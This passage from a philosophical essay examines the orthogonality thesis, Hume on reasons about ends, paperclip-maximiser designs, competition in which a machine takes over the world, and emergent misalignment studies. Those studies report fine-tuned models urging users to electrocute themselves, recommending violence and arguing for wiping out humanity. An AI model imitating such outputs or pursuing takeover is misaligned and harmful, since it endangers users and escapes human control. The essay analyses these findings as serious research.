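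John Broome argues that this position is unstable. His example is Maurice, who makes these choices:

- Between going to Rome and staying at home, he stays at home.
- Between mountaineering and going to Rome, he goes to Rome.
- Between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering.

Maurice seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home, which would violate transitivity. But he explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, whereas nobody would think him a coward for turning down Rome. He therefore regards "staying at home instead of going to Rome" and "staying at home instead of going mountaineering" as different outcomes. He prefers the first to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to the second, so his preferences are transitive.

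But the same method can excuse any agent, and Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" If an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, we can describe each option partly by its alternative, so that A offered against B is a different outcome from A offered against C. The three options become six outcomes, each of which appears in only one choice. No preference in one choice can then conflict with a preference in another, so the agent cannot violate transitivity whatever it chooses.

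A person who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples could use the same excuse and say that an apple she could have exchanged for a banana is a different thing from an apple she could have exchanged for an orange. If this redescription is always allowed, then her preferences, which are the standard example of inconsistency, are not inconsistent.

According to Mamou, Broome proposes two ways to keep transitivity from becoming empty. One is to count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes when the difference gives no rational ground for a preference. On either proposal, Maurice's defence depends on whether it is reasonable to care about looking like a coward. That may be reasonable,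 but it would be much harder to defend someone who cared whether the name of the option he turned down had an even number of letters.

Both proposals restrict what people may rationally prefer, so a moderate Humean cannot accept either. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) concludes that the moderate Humean must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean thinks that reason permits any pattern of preferences, even one that looks circular.

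### Sen's doubts about consistency

The economist Amartya Sen has a different objection to the idea of neutral consistency. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he calls the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent purely in themselves "essentially confused". He argues that we can tell whether a set of choices is consistent only by referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He answered yes to the title question of his 1995 chapter, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*

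Mamou gives an example from Sen in which a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the big apple and the small one, she takes the small one. If we consider only the fruit, her preferences form a cycle. Her choices make sense once we know that she thinks it would be greedy to take the larger of two apples. Another guest might make the same choices out of confusion, and a list of what each guest took would not be enough to distinguish them.

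Sen's argument is a serious objection to economists who want to study choices without considering the reasons for them, but a weaker objection to Hume. Although the guest's wish to be polite is external to her choices, it is still one of her own ends, and a follower of Hume can mention it without judging whether politeness is worth caring about. Robbins would probably have agreed with Sen that economists need to consider the reasons for choices. In his second edition he argues that they cannot define an end by outward behaviour alone, and have to consider what people value and expect. But he also wanted economists to refrain from judging people's ends.

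Broome goes further and argues that we must also judge whether a difference is worth caring about. Followers of Hume need to answer this argument.

### A Humean reply

The most natural reply is that an agent's own concerns determine how we should describe its options. We only have to find out whether Maurice worries about looking like a coward, not whether that worry is reasonable. His preferences are consistent if he has the worry, and inconsistent if he doesn't and has simply failed to notice that his choices are circular.

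James Dreier defended a reply of this kind in 1996. According to Mamou, Dreier proposed asking Maurice about a choice he could never face, between going mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. If Maurice says he would prefer to stay at home, this supports his claim that what he turns down matters to him.

Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong result. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so for her Rome, rather than home, changes with the alternative. She would still rather go mountaineering than stay at home after turning down Rome, so she fails Dreier's test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to every such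 imaginary choice, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must work through all of them to count as rational.

Mamou answers that decision theorists already assume that the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed a version of expected utility theory in the 1950s, made this a requirement. Decision theory has no account of how to find the right description, and Mamou thinks philosophers should develop one. But a follower of Hume can require the description to match what the agent cares about without adding a rule about what it ought to care about.

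Broome could ask how we can know what an agent cares about. If its choices are the only evidence, we can always attribute to it some strange concern that makes them consistent, and transitivity again places no constraint on what it may choose. But we have other evidence about humans. Maurice's explanation is believable if he also avoids looking like a coward at work and blushes when he remembers running away from a dog, but it looks like an excuse if he has never shown any such concern.

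The evidence can be even better for a machine with an installed utility function. Suppose the function counts paperclips and nothing else, but a fault causes the machine to give up one paperclip each time it swaps a steel clip for a brass one, the brass one for a copper one, and the copper one for a steel one. It ends up with a steel clip again and three fewer paperclips. An economist could still invent a function that makes each swap worthwhile by letting a clip's value depend on the alternative, but the engineers know that the installed function doesn't work that way. The machine has failed by the standard of its own goal, and we can see this without deciding whether paperclips are worth making.

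A follower of Hume can therefore accept part of Broome's conclusion. For any pattern of choices, there may be some possible agent whose concerns would make it consistent. But this does not mean that every agent may choose that way, because most agents do not have those concerns. This seems to me a good answer when there is independent evidence of what an agent cares about. Without such evidence, it is less convincing, and Broome can reasonably say that the demand for consistency has very little content.

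### If Broome is right

If the reply fails and consistency does require rational principles about what people may prefer, then some preferences are irrational because of what they are about, and Hume's claim is false. A follower of Hume could avoid this conclusion only by giving up the demand for consistency altogether.

Neither result would count against the orthogonality thesis. Even if a principle makes it irrational to care about the number of letters in a rejected option's name, an engineer could still build a machine that does, by writing a utility function that gives extra points for outcomes based on that number. The machine's preferences would be forbidden but possible, like those of the superhuman paperclip maximiser in Model A.

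Broome's argument would give a critic some support for premise 1 of the bridging argument, that some final goals are rationally defective. How much depends on which differences are worth caring about, and his argument does not settle that. If the difference between 100 paperclips and 300 gives no rational ground for a preference, a rational agent that had no use for paperclips would be indifferent between the two amounts. A machine whose program counted paperclips would still choose 300 unless great intelligence led it to discover and obey the principle, and the critic would also have to show that it would.

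## From possible agents to likely ones

Neither Hume's claim about ends nor expected utility theory shows that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. A defender of the orthogonality thesis needs other arguments, and the main ones concern what an agent must do to find effective plans and whether planning for paperclips differs from planning for something worthwhile. None of them involves a claim about reasons for ends. Even if these arguments succeed, they do not show how likely anyone is to build such a machine. That likelihood may depend partly on whether reason can assess ends.

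### An agent with unlimited computing power

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI receives observations and numerical rewards. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that could have produced its observations so far. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>, so simpler hypotheses count for more. If only two programs fit the observations and one is two bits longer, the shorter one gets four times the weight, which gives it a probability of 80 per cent. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

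AIXI follows the same procedure whatever the rewards are for. Armstrong notes that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal. An engineer could give AIXI one unit of reward for every paperclip that a camera detects. In theory, no other agent can outperform it at collecting rewards by more than a finite constant. AIXI looks like a counterexample to premise 5 of the bridging argument, which covers every possible agent that is intelligent enough. It might predict what moral philosophers will write, but it has no procedure for considering whether rewards are worth collecting.

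AIXI is an awkward example because no computer could carry out its calculations. It also pursues the reward signal rather than the paperclips, so it would do just as well by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera. Armstrong also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that calculates the future from the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside. This example avoids the camera problem because the supercomputer could predict the number of paperclips directly. Both examples support the weak form of the thesis, that an agent with the goal exists among possible designs, but only for designs that nobody could use.

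### Designing a machine that could exist

To get from these agents to real ones, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like super-agent to design an AI that could exist in our world and would make as many paperclips as possible. The super-agent would find the most effective design. It does not matter that the super-agent itself is impossible, because any design it would find must already be possible.

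This argument assumes that the best design would be highly intelligent. Suppose a critic thinks that every real-world mind above a certain level of intelligence gives up worthless goals. If the critic is right, the super-agent would choose a design just below that level, or a cleverer machine that made paperclips only as a means to something else, so its success would not refute the critic. Paul Christiano raises a related doubt in the discussion below Arbital's entry. He thinks that agents with unlimited resources can probably have any goal, but that this does not show how efficiently a limited agent could pursue one.

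Arbital answers that critics would have to explain why researchers could make existing but impractical agent designs practical only when the goal was a good one. These designs describe agents that can reflect on themselves, keep their goals and accept any goal a designer chooses. In early 2017, the latest design needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements it reasoned about. No known result suggests that a more efficient version would work for protecting life but not for making paperclips. This is a reason to doubt the critics' position, but it does not prove that efficient versions exist for both goals.

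Armstrong gives a more concrete argument using "Oracles", superintelligent machines that only answer questions, and do so accurately. Suppose somebody builds an Oracle and connects it to a machine of human-level intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The weaker machine lists possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would lead to, and takes the one that would produce the most paperclips. The combined system plans with superhuman skill to make paperclips. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must also deny that Oracles are possible.

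A critic could say that the Oracle would see how foolish the project was and refuse to help. But a machine that refused would not be an Oracle, so the critic would have to hold that nobody can build a machine that simply answers such questions. A better objection is that the combined system may not be a single agent, because the part that wants paperclips is no cleverer than a human and the superintelligent part has no wants. If the two parts together do count as an agent, the weak form is true of a machine that might exist. The strong form gets less support, because it requires that the agent need no complication beyond the difficulty of its goal, and combining two minds may be such a complication.

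### Making paperclips for pay

Arbital's best-known argument is for the strong form, and uses the example of aliens who pay a million dollars for each paperclip. People who wanted the money would have to answer the same questions about mines, factories and transport as an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake, so if people could answer them, the agent could too.

People working for the aliens would still grow food, because they couldn't make paperclips if they starved. In the same way, an agent that cared only about paperclips would look after whatever else it needed to make them. Some goals would remain impossible however much the aliens offered, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form of the thesis allows for this, because the difficulty lies in the goal itself.

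One reader of the entry objected that the argument is about how hard a goal is to achieve, not how hard it is to have. A woman who makes paperclips for the aliens can admit that paperclips are worthless and carry on, because she wants the money for her children. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake cannot give that kind of reason. If premises 2 to 4 of the bridging argument are true, it will give up its goal unless something stops it from seeing that the goal is worthless or from caring. Arbital accepts that the strong form would be false if a paperclip maximiser had to be less intelligent to avoid noticing how pointless its goal was. The comparison with paid workers therefore shows that an agent can plan well without believing that the result is worthwhile, but not that it could reflect on a worthless final goal and keep it.

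Armstrong suggests a way to build the employer into the machine. He observes that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and that the gun does not make them less intelligent. A programmer could build a machine from a clever part that wants above all to survive and a simple part that counts paperclips and erases the clever part if there are too few. The clever part could know that paperclips are worthless and still work hard to make them. Like the Oracle, this design supports the weak form of the thesis better than the strong one.

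Supporters of the strong form also disagree about how exact the equality has to be. Yudkowsky suggests that it is enough if a paperclip maximiser could think with about 95 per cent of the efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had understood the thesis to require that the gap in efficiency shrink towards nothing as agents become more sophisticated, and he doubts that it does. For instance, a complex mind might need constant effort to stop some of its internal processes from spreading in ways that undermine its overall goal. A mind with simpler values could let them spread and avoid that effort. None of these obstacles depends on whether the goal is good.

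### What assessable ends would change

If reason can assess ends, and intelligent systems usually respond to reasons about them, superintelligent paperclip maximisers might still be possible, but they might be rarer than otherwise.

If ten groups independently build superintelligent systems, and each system has a 90 per cent chance of responding to reasons about ends, the chance that all ten respond is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one does not is therefore about 65 per cent. If each system had a 99 per cent chance of responding, the chance of at least one failure would fall to about 10 per cent, but with a hundred such systems it would rise to 63 per cent. These figures assume that the systems succeed or fail independently. If the ten groups all copied one design with a 90 per cent chance of responding, so that either all the systems responded or none did,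 the chance of a failure would be only 10 per cent.

A system that does not respond to reasons may still have a good goal if its developers gave it one. Suppose training produces a bad goal in 20 per cent of systems, and a system that responds to reasons always replaces a bad goal with a good one. If 90 per cent of systems respond to reasons, regardless of their initial goal, only 2 per cent end up with a bad goal (0.2 × 0.1). The chance that at least one of ten systems has a bad goal is about 18 per cent, compared with about 89 per cent if none of them responds to reasons.

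If Hume is right, there are no reasons about ends, so no system can correct its goal by responding to them. A follower of Hume can still expect most superintelligent machines to have good goals if developers are careful and training works well. Someone who agrees with Parfit that there are reasons about ends can expect many machines to have bad goals if developers are careless and few machines respond to those reasons. The dispute about reason affects only how many machines would correct a bad goal, and only if some machines do respond to reasons.

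### Using a weak thesis to support a strong conclusion

Some critics complain that people who warn about AI defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and then use it as a claim about what is likely. Three claims are easy to run together:

- Almost any goal could go with great intelligence.
- There is a substantial chance that a superintelligent machine will have dangerous goals.
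- Intelligence and goals are unrelated, so a superintelligent machine will almost certainly have goals that are bad for humans, since most possible goals are.

The word "orthogonal" may encourage the confusion, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom's graph shows which agents could exist, not how common each kind will be. A baker could put almost anything in a loaf, including gravel, but we can't infer from this how many loaves contain gravel. Counting the possible ingredients doesn't help either, because bakers don't choose ingredients at random, just as developers don't choose their machines' goals at random.

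Armstrong's claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on final goals can mislead. He defends it for machines that people could actually build, for which he admits he has not proved the orthogonality thesis. The claim could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that knowing a machine's intelligence does not help predict its goals. His arguments from possible designs support only the first reading.

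The complaint is fair when a writer concludes that a paperclip maximiser is probable just because it is possible. It applies less to Armstrong's practical conclusion that designers should not rely on intelligence to produce good goals. Arbital similarly uses the thesis to argue that people could build a machine with good goals but could also fail, and that the machine would not automatically correct their mistake. Showing that failure is likely would require evidence about how developers build machines.

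### Competition between goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay on an online forum, accepts that paperclip maximisers are possible but argues that competition is unlikely to produce them. It also accepts that an intelligent machine may lack human values, which is the point the example illustrates. But its author complains that the example leads people to assume a machine could keep such a crude goal through endless reflection and self-improvement, which the essay denies.

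According to the essay, keeping such a goal puts a machine at a disadvantage. As the machine learns more physics, it has to keep working out which arrangements of particles count as paperclips. It also has to resist changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. A rival that values intelligence and power for their own sake avoids both problems, so such rivals should win over time. The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land, and its author does not expect the winners to be kind to humans.

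The essay grants the natural objection that a paperclip maximiser can seek intelligence and power as means, but answers that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up as its understanding of the world changes. How much this matters depends on the size of the resulting handicap. In Christiano's simple model, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap would still win about 48 per cent of the time. He adds that the handicap would matter more in a longer contest, as luck evened out, or in one with more competitors. The essay's argument is therefore weakest for a short race between two machines.

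A short competition might also be the last, because a machine with a crude goal could gain control of everything and prevent new rivals from arising. The essay treats this as the main difficulty for its view, and replies that keeping permanent control would take enormous intelligence. But a superintelligent paperclip maximiser has that intelligence, and once it has no rivals, a slightly inefficient goal will not make it lose.

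It is also unclear whether competition favours intelligence. One reader pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt.

If the essay is right, being good does not make a goal more likely. Competition could eliminate a machine that wants to relieve suffering as easily as one that wants paperclips, if keeping either goal puts a machine at a disadvantage. As in Model B, the obstacle would not depend on which goals are reasonable.

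### Reward functions and human texts

Evidence about existing systems is more useful for judging what developers are likely to build. Dung points out that most advanced AI systems go through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize its score on a reward function that its designers choose. Designers can train systems to excel at very many reward functions, including foolish ones. For example, a system playing a video game may learn to score highly by moving in circles forever. It is extremely good at getting points, but nothing in its training leads it to play the game as its designers intended.

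Dung acknowledges limits to this argument. The rewards must not be too rare, or the system will learn nothing. Researchers also do not know whether a wide variety of reward functions could teach a system to solve many kinds of complex real-world problems. If only some could, great intelligence would indirectly restrict an agent's goals. The argument also assumes that a system has a goal if it behaves in a certain pattern, and it may not apply to systems that learn in other ways.

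Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn to predict the next word by training on enormous numbers of human texts. Heylighen thinks they absorb values along with facts, because most of the people who wrote those texts accept ordinary ethical norms. A model asked for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible will not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that plausible.

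He also argues that intelligence needs values to work. An agent that tried to consider every possible obstacle to making paperclips, from termites to sunspots, would never finish. Humans and language models avoid this because their many values direct them to what is relevant. This is a good reason to doubt that a planner could succeed by calculating every consequence of every action. But an agent can have a sense of what is relevant to paperclips without a sense of decency, just as a burglar can notice which features of a house matter to him without respecting its owner.

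Heylighen's point about texts is stronger as a claim about likelihood. If the most capable machines learn mainly from human writing, many of them may start with something like ordinary human values, whether or not reason can assess ends. How reassuring this is depends on how stable those values are.

### Training that changes behaviour more widely than intended

Betley and colleagues accidentally changed the apparent values of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent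 misalignment.

The effect does not depend on computer code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same result in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to 26.8 per cent of unrelated prompts after training on medical material, 34.5 per cent after financial material and 27.3 per cent after sports material. Each percentage is based on eight answers to each of 168 prompts.

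How often the effect appears depends on the model, the questions and the training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked their eight main questions because the answers were interesting. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on these, but only about 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had chosen in advance.

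Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences, three times each. One sentence began by describing a friend's betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

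GPT-4o again became more misaligned on every test, but only two of the twelve open models did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In five of the seven runs where the effect appeared, they could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task.

Domingues and colleagues examined whether models merely become less competent. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen narrow datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded items from the field each model had trained on. They also trained models on control versions of twelve of the datasets, which had the same prompts but good answers, and these models hardly changed.

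Their measure of change is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the rate of bad behaviour before training and *r′* is the rate afterwards. A model that went from 20 per cent to 60 per cent would score 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, because its rate rose half of the way to 100 per cent. They measured ability separately, with tests of scientific knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The figures below are averages over the thirteen datasets.

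| Model | Change towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
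| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B are the clearest cases of behaviour changing without a loss of ability, since both behaved noticeably worse but did slightly better on the ability tests. But both also gave fewer coherent answers, so their training did some general damage. Ministral's behaviour changed most, but it also lost the most ability, which may explain part of its score.

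The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. This might mean that developers have made recent models more robust, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method, which altered only some parts of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, may have had less effect on that model. Gemma-4-31B still became considerably more deceptive, with a deception score of 0.425.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more likely to become misaligned after bad training (a correlation of 0.67). Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. If intelligence made models respond to reasons about how to behave, one might expect larger models to resist such training better. Size is only a rough guide to intelligence, but neither result supports that expectation.

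Developers can influence how common the effect is, though not every precaution works. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models trained on ordinary conversations as well as bad advice showed significant misalignment, at 18 per cent. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a failed attempt to prevent the effect much earlier in training. Of four models with different early training, the one given extra material to encourage good behaviour behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

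These results count against relying on the values that Heylighen thinks language models absorb from human texts. A model may usually give decent answers because they are common in its training data, and a small amount of further training can make other answers more likely. Human texts also contain many villains, and one proposed explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned to imitate.

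### Whether the models' final goals changed

The experiments are much weaker evidence about final goals. They measure what models write when they answer a question or complete a sentence. A model that recommends violence in a quarter of its answers and gives harmless advice in the rest fails Armstrong's informal test for having violence as a goal, because its outcomes vary too much. It may have no final goal, or it may have the same final goal as before but worse habits.

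The changes can also be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. When the lengths were made equal, further training could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back out. The experiments provided little evidence of a stable change inside the models. These results make it harder to say that the models had acquired a new goal, although a goal that engineers can easily change may still be a goal.

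Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier good behaviour instead of creating something new. They found that the models that behaved best at the start tended to deteriorate most. If they are right, a model that talks about ruling the world after learning to write insecure code need not have begun to want power.

The experiments also don't test whether a model that recognises a reason will act on it. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour directly, without first persuading it of anything. Observing a model state a moral objection to an action and then carry it out would come closer to testing premises 3 and 4. But the model could state the objection because it has learned what people say, which is also why Dung's amoral professor of ethics says that lying is wrong. And a superintelligent system might respond to reasons that these models do not.

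Training can change behaviour without going through reasons, though, and this matters for the question of likelihood. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps but was not yet significantly more misaligned than the copy that learned secure code. By step 40 it was significantly more misaligned, although any reasons not to threaten a friend with a gun had stayed the same.
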